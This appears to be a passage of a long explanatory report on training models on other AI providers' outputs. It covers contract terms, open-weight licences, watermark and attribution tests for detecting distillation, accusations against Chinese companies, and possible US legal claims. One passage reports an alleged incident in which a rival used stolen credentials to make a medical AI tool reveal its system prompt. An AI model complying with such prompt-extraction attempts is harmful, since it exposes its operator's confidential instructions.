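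How the developer collected the prompts matters too. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid automated extraction of "data or Output", and "data" is broad enough to include prompts. A developer who uses a script to copy thousands of prompts from the website could break this rule, but a user who downloads their own history with OpenAI's export tool probably doesn't. Under Anthropic's wording, somebody who used Claude mainly to collect prompts for a competing model might break the contract even if they threw away every reply.

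Using replies only as context is harder to defend. In the earlier conversation, the service says "Sydney" and the user objects, "Isn't it Canberra?" A developer who masks the reply computes no loss on "Sydney", but the word is still part of the input from which the student predicts the objection, so it affects how training changes the student's parameters. OpenAI bans using output to develop a model, and masking changes only how the developer uses that output.

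The student in that example would be a user simulator, which might not compete with ChatGPT. But if the developer then used the simulator to train a rival assistant, OpenAI could argue that its output had helped to develop the assistant. The contract doesn't specify how many steps away a model has to be before the ban stops applying.

The word "develop" also covers more than training on replies. A developer might ask ChatGPT to grade a student model's answers and then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student would not be trained on any text that ChatGPT wrote, but the developer would still have used ChatGPT's output to develop it.

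### The provider's own right to train on conversations

OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to use both sides of a conversation to develop and improve its services. Other providers have similar rights, and their defaults differ between services.

| Service | Does the provider train on conversations by default? | How to change this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Yes | Turn off a setting or file a request |
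| OpenAI API and business accounts | No | The customer can opt in |
| Claude, consumer | Yes | Opt out in account settings, with exceptions |
| Gemini app, signed in | Yes | Turn off Gemini Apps Activity |
| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes | Use the paid service |
| Grok, signed in | Yes | Opt out |
| Grok, signed out | Yes | No opt-out |

ChatGPT users can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" or by filing a request in OpenAI's privacy portal. The company says either is enough, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Neither affects conversations that OpenAI has already used for training. In September, some users on Hacker News reported that the setting had come back on after an app update or a change of plan, though several in the EU said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Nobody has confirmed the users'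 reports, but checking the setting after an update takes only a few seconds.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on a conversation even after the user has opted out of training, if the user gives feedback on it or it is flagged for a safety review. Users who have opted out may therefore want to avoid rating replies that contain anything private.

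The January 2025 essay criticises AI companies for claiming the right to train on almost anything while denying their competitors the right to train on model outputs. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't release users from a contract they have accepted. Opting out of having their conversations used for training doesn't release them either. OpenAI's terms for teachers bar them from using output to develop competing models, even though OpenAI doesn't train on their conversations by default.

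### Licences for open-weight models

Someone who downloads a model gets a licence from its developer instead of terms of service. The simplest are MIT and Apache 2.0, software licences that predate language models. Both let people use, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the required notices. Neither restricts what people do with text the model generates, so they can train any student model on it, including one that competes with the original.

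The table gives the main conditions that the Apache Software Foundation found for several recent models and two older ones.

| Model | Licence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 | MIT | None on replies |
| Gemma 4, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | None on replies |
| Kimi K2 series | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | Custom | Businesses that host models or sell coding assistants need a separate licence once revenue passes $50 million over twelve months |
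| Kimi K3 | Custom | Model-hosting businesses above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Research licence | No commercial use; students trained on its replies must credit Qwen if distributed |
| DeepSeek-V3, original version | Custom | Limits on how people use the model also apply to its output |

The newest Chinese models differ in how permissive their licences are. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 use the plain MIT licence, and Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 uses Apache 2.0. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 have custom licences, which mainly protect the developers' hosting businesses and don't seem aimed at people who train on replies. Kimi K3's licence could still affect datasets, because its exemption for internal use doesn't cover making the model's outputs available to third parties. A large hosting company that generated a dataset with K3 and sold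 it couldn't rely on the exemption.

Meta's Llama licence has become less strict about training on the models' replies. With Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta did not allow anyone to use the replies to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed this on conditions. A developer who distributes a model trained on the replies must give it a name that begins with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". This applies even to a Qwen model trained on Llama 3.1's replies. The Apache review puts Llama 2 and Llama 4 in the same row, although Llama 2's licence forbids this training and Llama 4's allows it on conditions.

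Some people want a model's licence to cover students, the models trained on its output. The forum discussion *Distillation and OSS Licensing* examines a draft licence that treats a student as a derivative of the original model, so anyone who distributed the student might have to use the same licence. One participant compared this to the maker of a graphics program claiming control over every picture drawn with it, which the open-source community wouldn't accept. Another replied that the draft covers only models built to imitate the original, and only because the user agreed to this when downloading the original. Even on that view, the clause wouldn't bind someone who had only copied published replies and had never accepted the licence.

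A company that hosts an open-weight model can also add its own restrictions. For one open Qwen model, NanoGPT lists 35 hosts that permit training on the model's replies and 21 that don't. NanoGPT counts a host as permitting such training if the model's licence is permissive and the host's terms don't mention the subject, so some of the 35 may never have considered the question. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by downloading the model and running it.

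### How the Apache Software Foundation reads the terms

The Apache review is about whether programmers can contribute code written with an AI tool to open-source projects. Anyone may reuse that code, so the foundation checks whether a provider's restrictions also apply to people who receive the output. The review is still a draft and covers only public terms, not contracts that companies have negotiated with providers.

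On this test, ordinary output from ChatGPT and Claude passes, although both companies ban using it to train competing models. The entry for Lovable, a tool that builds apps, shows why. Lovable's users may not train a competing model on its output, but the foundation treats this as an obligation on the user, not on the people who receive the user's code.

The terms in two other entries fail. Windsurf, a coding tool, applies its restriction on competing products to the output itself. Google intends its rules for replies that draw on its search results to bind third parties as well as the customer. The foundation doesn't decide whether Google can bind people who never agreed to the rules, but it tells contributors to ask before using such output.

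A pass in this review supports the view that a ChatGPT customer's promise not to train a rival model on the replies doesn't bind everyone who later receives the text. However, courts don't have to accept a software foundation's reading, and a pass doesn't give the customer permission to train such a model.

### Four cases

People who train only on their own prompts have a strong position, because they usually own the text and OpenAI's ban on using output doesn't cover it. Someone who exported three years of ChatGPT prompts and deleted the replies could probably train even a competing model on them. They would first have to remove pasted replies, other people's writing and personal data, and their employer may own anything they wrote at work. The new usage policies leave some doubt for business customers, who promised in the May 2025 agreement not to use "Customer Content", which includes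 prompts, in ways that violate OpenAI's policies.

Whether people may train a model on their own full conversations depends on which model they are training. Suppose a shop built a support assistant on OpenAI's API and kept 10,000 conversations. The table applies OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement to four plans for using them.

| Planned use of the conversations | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Training an internal model that sorts emails | Yes, under the exception for classifiers |
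| Fine-tuning an OpenAI model through OpenAI's service | Yes, under the exception for OpenAI's own models |
| Training an open-weight support assistant for the shop's own customers | Uncertain |
| Training a general chatbot to sell | No |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's terms allow the support assistant, because the shop wouldn't sell it but would use it to replace a service it now buys from OpenAI. Masking the replies wouldn't change any of these answers. The shop could ask OpenAI for written permission, or delete the replies and regenerate them with an open-weight model.

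Cancelling the contract might not help the shop either. The May 2025 agreement lists the clauses that continue after it ends, and the clause containing the ban isn't among them. A former customer could argue that it was free to train on its old replies. But the agreement also preserves obligations that arose before it ended, and OpenAI could argue that the ban was one of them, so building a product on the customer's argument would be risky.

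A public dataset of other people's conversations is the least certain case. A developer who has never accepted the provider's terms has made no promise to the provider. Eric Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that OpenAI's ban binds only the user who generated the text, and that this user can publish it under a permissive licence for others to train on. Hartford writes as a model developer, not a lawyer, but the Apache review is consistent with his argument.

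Most developers have an account with OpenAI, and the contract's definitions may help them. The consumer terms define output as what "you" receive in response to your own input. In the May 2025 business agreement, input comes from the customer and the people who use the customer's account or app. On that reading, a stranger's ChatGPT conversation isn't the developer's output, so the ban doesn't cover it. OpenAI could answer that the activities it bans in the consumer terms are examples of a broader rule against harmful or abusive use. Under Anthropic's wording, a developer who downloads old Claude conversations hasn't accessed the service to get them. These arguments would be much weaker if the developer had paid other people to collect the conversations.

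Even if the provider's contract doesn't apply, the people who typed the prompts still have rights. The developer should find out whether those people agreed to the release of their prompts, and should not use the dataset if nobody knows.

The holder of the example log needs to know where the log came from. If the holder ran the app in which users typed their prompts, and that app used OpenAI's API, the holder's promise to OpenAI covers all 10,000 replies. If the holder downloaded the log from a public website, the promise may not apply, but the holder has less reason to believe the users gave permission.

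Replies from a permissively licensed model are the safest of the four to train on. A developer who runs the model on its own computers can train any student model on them and sell the result. The developer has to check the licence for the exact version, since DeepSeek released R1 under MIT but the original V3 under a custom licence. Using the prompts requires separate permission. If the model's original developer trained it on a commercial provider's replies without permission, the MIT licence doesn't settle that provider's complaint. But someone who only downloaded the model has made no promise to the provider, so the complaint would more likely be against the original developer.

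## Judging a claim that one model was trained on another

A provider that accuses a competitor of training on its replies has to show that the competitor collected them and then trained a model on them. Most of the published evidence concerns only the collection, because the competitor usually holds the records of any training.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
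|---|---|---|
| Account and traffic records | Who collected replies, and how many | Don't cover what happened to the replies afterwards |
| Similar wording | Two models write alike | Both may have learned from the same text |
| A model giving another model's name | The training data probably contained that name | The name is all over the web |
| Traces of a watermark | Marked text was in the training data | The provider must have marked its replies beforehand |
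| An attribution test | Which candidate teacher's text fits the student best | The real source may not be among the candidates |
| Documents and testimony | What the developer did, and why | Rarely public, and often vague |

Account records are the best evidence that someone collected a model's replies, but a person who collects a million replies may be comparing products or cleaning data rather than training a model. People outside the provider also normally can't check the records.

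If a model gives the wrong name for itself or its developer, that is weak evidence that it was trained on another model's outputs. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, including one from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and a model from the French company Mistral named Anthropic. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), GPT-4 called itself GPT-3, and Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as a Baidu model. After a model from the Chinese company iFlytek sent a user to an OpenAI developer link, iFlytek blamed a common dataset that contained such links.

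Lambert thinks some Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers fine-tuned them on Claude's replies. This is plausible, especially for a model that does it often. But a developer can delete the name from the training text in minutes, so a model that gets its own name right may still have been trained on another model's replies.

### Watermarks

A provider can make its replies easier to trace by watermarking them. In a common method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of, say, a random quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours those tokens. The list keeps changing, so readers don't notice a pattern. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which make up about 25% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

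Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the same preference. They had one of Meta's Llama models write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. They tested this student by feeding it new watermarked text and counting how often it predicted a green token next.

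A test that covers enough tokens can detect a very small preference for green ones. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens, of which about 56,250 should be green if the student has never seen the watermark. Chance alone would raise the share from 25% to 25.4% or higher in fewer than one in 100,000 tests.

When Sander and colleagues could see the student's predictions, they reached that level of confidence with 5% watermarked text in the training data. When they could see only its written answers, they needed about 10%. If the provider had kept the exact replies it sent to the suspect, 1% was enough in both cases. A second round of fine-tuning, on human-written text, weakened the evidence but didn't remove it. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong from a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text, rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

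If done carelessly, the test can flag a model that was never trained on watermarked text. A model given watermarked text during the test may repeat phrases from it, and those phrases contain green tokens. Until Sander and colleagues excluded the repeated phrases, models that had not been trained on watermarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when tested on their answers. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a related error, in which such a model predicts too many green tokens because it writes like the model that produced the test text.

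Stronger watermarks tend to make replies worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduced this loss of quality by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. On school maths problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.01. Even with a threshold of 0.01, a provider that tested 300 models that had not been trained on its outputs would expect to accuse the developers of three of them wrongly.

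A watermark can't help with replies that a provider generated before it started using one. Anthropic doesn't mention a watermark in its February 2026 accusations against three Chinese companies.

### Attribution tests

Without a watermark, an investigator can compare the suspected student with several possible teachers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this with an earlier version of the student, called the reference. They collect replies from each candidate teacher and calculate

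score = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

where ℓ_S is the student's average loss per token on those replies and ℓ_R is the reference's. The score measures how much better the student has become at predicting that teacher. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| Candidate | Student's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Teacher B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

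The student predicts B's replies best, but the reference model already predicted those well. The student improves on the reference model more for A's replies, so A is the more likely teacher. The test reports distillation only if the top candidate leads by more than a set threshold on each of two separate sets of prompts.

Rawat and colleagues tried this on 19 small students they had trained on replies from known teachers. When they assumed the teacher was one of four candidates, the test identified it every time. A simpler measure based on shared phrases never identified OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B when it was the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) had also found that similar output doesn't reliably identify the teacher.

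It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. To measure false alarms, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test identified another model as the teacher. The results depended on whether they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, repeated the test and compared it with their own method, SCOUT, which needs only the models' generated text. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, and compares the student's counts with each candidate's. It also adjusts for similarity among the candidates.

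| Test and students | Students detected | False alarms, familiar teacher | False alarms, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, original maths results | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| The same test, repeated on maths | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| The same test, repeated on conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| SCOUT, maths | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

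SCOUT looks much better, though its developers ran the comparison. It also identified DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher of all 12 public models that other groups had built by further training models trained on R1's outputs. In those tests SCOUT always had to pick one of the candidates, so the results don't show how often it would name a teacher for a model that wasn't trained on any of them.

Both methods can fail to identify the true teacher, so a negative result doesn't rule it out. When Rawat and colleagues had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces, their test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any student. Outside investigators face the same problem with Claude and GPT, whose providers hide the traces. SCOUT became much less accurate when the candidates included models closely related to the true teacher, and Jang and colleagues found that enough further training could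 make the source unrecoverable.

### Second-hand text

A model can carry traces of another model even if its developer never used that model's service. People post chatbot replies on websites, and developers collect those pages as training data. If a base model trains on 10 trillion tokens and 0.1% of them are ChatGPT's replies, that is 10 billion tokens, about as much text as the OpenThoughts 3 collection.

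Comparing a student with an earlier version of itself removes some of this effect, since both versions may have been trained on the same pages. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of newer pages, which are likely to contain more generated text.

Traces can also pass through an intermediate model. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi had learned from GPT or Claude, Inkling could resemble them even if Thinking Machines had used only Kimi, an open-weight model.

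A resemblance between two models can be misleading. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the top candidates for a model it had been trained on were DeepSeek-R1 and a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ. Taken literally, this result would mean that OpenAI had trained on Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues suggest that all three models may have been influenced by OpenAI's o1. They also warn that the result is very uncertain, because the only OpenAI model they could use as a reference was the much older GPT-2 XL.

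The false-alarm rates in the table don't cover this problem. Both studies measured how often a test identified the wrong teacher after the right one had been removed, but not how often it would implicate a developer whose model had picked up the identified teacher's text second-hand.

### How likely a flagged model is to be guilty

Even a fairly accurate test can accuse many innocent developers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models were trained directly on a certain teacher's replies. A test flags 90% of those, or 270, and 20% of the other 700, or 140. The probability that a flagged model was trained directly is

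270 / (270 + 140) = 66%

About a third of the accusations would be false. If only 50 of the 1,000 models had been trained directly, the figure would fall to 19%. An accusation is therefore more likely to be true if the investigator already had good reason to suspect the model than if the model was found by searching every model on the market.

A second test helps only if its errors have different causes from the first test's. If the errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that a model flagged by both tests had been trained on the other model. But if second-hand text caused the same false positives in both tests, the probability could stay at 66%. Account records are more useful as a second source of evidence because text on the web doesn't affect them.

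SCOUT could still produce false alarms despite the zeros in its rows. If the true rate were 15%, a sample of 19 cases where the suspected model had not been trained on the other would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20. With that rate and SCOUT's detection rate on maths, a flagged model in the first example would have about a 73% chance of having been trained on the other model.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

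Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning traces around the release of R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood.

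The most relevant outside test is by Rawat and colleagues, who include an OpenAI employee and received some funding from the company. The test ranked o1 and the QwQ preview near the top of the list of possible teachers for R1. R1 also seemed to have learned o1's tendency to use unusual characters. But this sign was more than ten times as strong in R1 as in student models that had actually trained on o1, so the choice of reference model may explain much of it. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the results don't show whether DeepSeek took o1's text from OpenAI's service or found it elsewhere.

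### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic published more detail in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and technical infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that data from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A developer collecting training data would probably switch in this way, but a company comparing models might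 too.

Anthropic didn't publish the records behind these claims. It gave one approximate example of a prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and said the prompt was suspicious only because so many requests were nearly identical to it. Readers have to trust Anthropic's count, its identification of the account holders and its view of why they wanted the replies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the account evidence it describes is the right kind of evidence to show who collected the text.

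In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is more than the total for the three companies named in February.

### The American government's accusations

In a memo on 23 April 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios made a general accusation that actors, mostly based in China, were distilling American models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

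In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI were more specific, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this wording is cautious, since a government can be aware of the extraction without directing it.

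For each company, the agencies name American models that it allegedly used. They don't show the records behind these lists or explain how they know which replies went into which Chinese model. Outsiders therefore can't check the claims, though the agencies may have good reasons to protect their sources.

Some details of the agencies' accusation are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone train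 on its output. These problems are a reason not to rely on any single entry without further evidence, but they don't disprove the main accusation.

The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert had argued in August that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies may have evidence that Lambert hasn't seen, but they haven't published any.

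### Musk's testimony and the Chinese replies

The clearest public admission concerns xAI, Elon Musk's American company. During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, an OpenAI lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer took that as a yes, Musk said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*.

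An admission in court from the head of xAI is stronger evidence than a resemblance between models. But it doesn't establish which xAI model was involved, how much text the company used or how it got the text. WIRED also presented the exchange as the best version its reporter could capture, not as an official transcript.

China has rejected the accusations. PC Gamer reported that its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander". After the agencies published their advisory in September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

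A general denial doesn't answer a claim about particular accounts. The companies could respond more convincingly by letting an independent auditor examine their training data, and the American providers could let the same auditor examine their account records.

### How much text the companies collected

Estimating how much text a company collected requires both the number of exchanges and their length. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company and compares the results with known training sets.

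| Text | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 500 million |
| DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| R1's fine-tuning data, as estimated by Epoch AI | 6.4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 10 billion |
| Fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's alleged use of Claude | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax's alleged use of Claude | 130–325 billion |
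| Alibaba's alleged use of Claude | 280–700 billion |

The estimates for Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba are larger than any of the training sets in the table, but they depend almost entirely on the assumed length of each exchange. Long coding sessions can easily reach 10,000 tokens, while a message and reply in ShareChat average about 1,250. At 1,250 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's set. Developers also train on less than they collect, because they discard many replies and use others to grade or clean existing data.

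*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the volumes would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal share of Lambert's total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as R1's set. But the shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than R1's set. DeepSeek may have used other American models or accounts that Anthropic missed, but the published count doesn't show that Claude contributed much to its models.

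### How much the companies gained

The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the distillation as evidence that it is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Its scale and sophistication show that the companies valued the text, but not how much their models improved.

CNAS argues that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as dependent on shortcuts, and small experiments by the research group Epoch AI in which distillation improved scores on some benchmarks. The argument about effort is reasonable, but a company would also collect replies for a modest gain if they cost less than the alternatives. CNAS acknowledges that the pattern of Chinese models' scores is inconclusive, since the models could be strong in maths and coding because of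 distillation or because their developers concentrated on those subjects.

Lambert thinks the effect is smaller. He expects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible impact, but accepts that the larger volumes could meaningfully improve a model's fine-tuning. Replies from a stronger model help most when a developer enters a new field and has no good examples of its own. After that, the developer still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls such text very useful for starting a model's reasoning ability, but not the main reason for Chinese progress.

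Lambert builds open models, so he may be inclined to defend the methods they depend on, but the public research mostly supports him on reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment with reasoning summaries, for example, the student model gained most of its score on one security test during training that followed distillation, though distillation may have made that training more effective.

Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American replies and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the base models or the data. The evidence so far makes it likely that Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough text to improve particular skills, such as coding with tools, and they may have saved considerable time by doing so. It doesn't show that they would have failed to build strong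 models without that text.

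## What providers and governments can do about a breach

A provider that catches a customer training a competing model on its replies can close the account without going to court. To get damages, or an order that the customer stop using the student model, it has to sue, and no claim in American law fits the situation well. When Lemley and Henderson reviewed the law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), AI companies had not yet tried to enforce such restrictions in court. OpenAI and Anthropic also made their accusations in February 2026 without filing lawsuits.

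| Claim | What the provider must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Third parties made no promise, and the loss is hard to measure |
| Copyright infringement | The provider owns copyright in the text, and somebody copied it | Generated replies usually have no copyright in the United States |
| Trade secret theft | The provider kept valuable information secret, and somebody got it by improper means | The provider sends replies to anyone who pays |
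| Unauthorised computer access | Somebody entered a system without permission and caused a loss | An ordinary customer has permission |
| Unfair competition | A competitor used dishonest or otherwise unlawful methods | Copyright law may override the claim |

### Breach of contract

A provider's obvious claim against a customer who accepted the ban is breach of contract. Suppose a shop paid a provider $45 for the 3 million reply tokens in the example log, trained its own support assistant on them, and then cancelled the provider's $500-a-month service. The provider could claim $6,000 for each year of lost business. But the shop could answer that it would have left anyway and trained the assistant on an open-weight model's replies, so the breach caused the provider no loss. A court order to stop using the assistant might be worth more to the provider than damages.

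Someone who downloads the log from a public website has made no promise to the provider. The provider may still be able to sue a company for tortious interference if the company knowingly got a customer to break the contract. That claim would fit a developer that paid contractors to collect replies. Even a clear win against a company in China might bring in little money, because China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments.

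### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A provider's contract claim could also fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state-law claim, such as breach of contract, fails if it gives someone roughly the same control over copying that federal copyright law would.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), which Lemley and Henderson cite, a federal court in California dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that copied public posts and sold the data. X's terms banned this copying, but the judge held that X couldn't use its terms to control posts its users owned, because that would create a private copyright system conflicting with the one Congress had set up.

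AI providers are in a similar position, since they give customers the rights in a reply but still want to limit what customers do with it. They have a better argument than X in one respect, because the posts on X were already public, whereas a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until a customer who has accepted the terms asks for it.

An older appeals court decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), favours providers. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that banned commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online. The listings had no copyright, but the court enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York ruled against a lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A provider's chances therefore depend partly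 on where it sues.

The wording of the ban also matters. A provider could argue that a ban on developing competing models is not a substitute for copyright, because copyright limits copying but doesn't stop anyone from learning from a text. The customer could reply that the ban therefore conflicts more with copyright law, since it restricts the use of ideas that the law deliberately leaves free.

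A provider might also argue that preemption doesn't apply because machine-written text is outside copyright. Lemley and Henderson doubt this. They point out that facts don't have human authors either, but copyright law still overrides state-law claims over facts in a literary work. When they wrote, no court had directly decided the question for machine-written text.

Preemption can also defeat unfair competition claims. Lemley and Henderson cite *Lipscher v. LRP Publications* (2001), in which copyright law overrode claims of unfair competition and deceptive trade practices over an uncopyrighted database. A provider would do better to base its claim on lies a user told when opening an account than on the copying itself.

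### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An ordinary reply doesn't qualify, because the provider sends it to a customer who may publish it. The provider could argue instead that the secret is the model's ability, which one reply doesn't reveal but millions might.

*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives this argument some support. Compulife's website gave the public free insurance quotes, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. An appeals court held that this could be theft of the secret database behind the quotes, even though anyone could get a single quote. But the competitor copied part of a database, while a student model learns to write similar text.

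OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, came close to testing how trade secret law applies to chatbots. In February 2025, it accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of logging in with stolen medical credentials and getting the tool to output its system prompt, the hidden instructions that control its behaviour. *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the claims included trade secret theft, computer fraud and breach of contract.

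According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Gershenson and Pope (2026), two lawyers writing in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe the counterargument that a company can sell a program to the public and still keep its source code secret.

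No court decided which side was right. OpenEvidence amended its complaint, dropping its trade secret and copyright claims and keeping its breach of contract claim, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. It then dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence also settled with a third company, Veracity Health, and by early November 2025 only the Doximity suit was still active of the three, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

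A system prompt is a more plausible trade secret than an ordinary reply, because its owner tries to hide it. Providers also hide full reasoning traces, so they would have a better claim over those than over replies. But OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim even though it involved hidden text, which is a bad sign for a provider claiming that replies it sold are trade secrets.

A provider would also have to connect the accounts that collected the replies to the company that trained on them. xAI failed to make a similar connection when it accused OpenAI of stealing secrets through former xAI employees. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, but allowed xAI to amend it, because xAI hadn't pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

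### Unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who enter a computer system, or part of one, without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it didn't matter. By the same logic, customers who train a model on replies from their own accounts probably don't break it.

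The claim is much stronger against someone the provider has banned who returns under a false name. The provider normally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, but the cost of investigating the accounts can count towards this. Even if the provider wins, the developer wouldn't necessarily have to give up the student model, because the claim is about the false accounts and not about training.

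### The ruling against Ross Intelligence

If copyright covered a model's replies, it would be the provider's strongest claim, because copyright binds people who never signed a contract. A 2026 ruling against Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research company, shows how a court might treat training on a competitor's copyrighted text.

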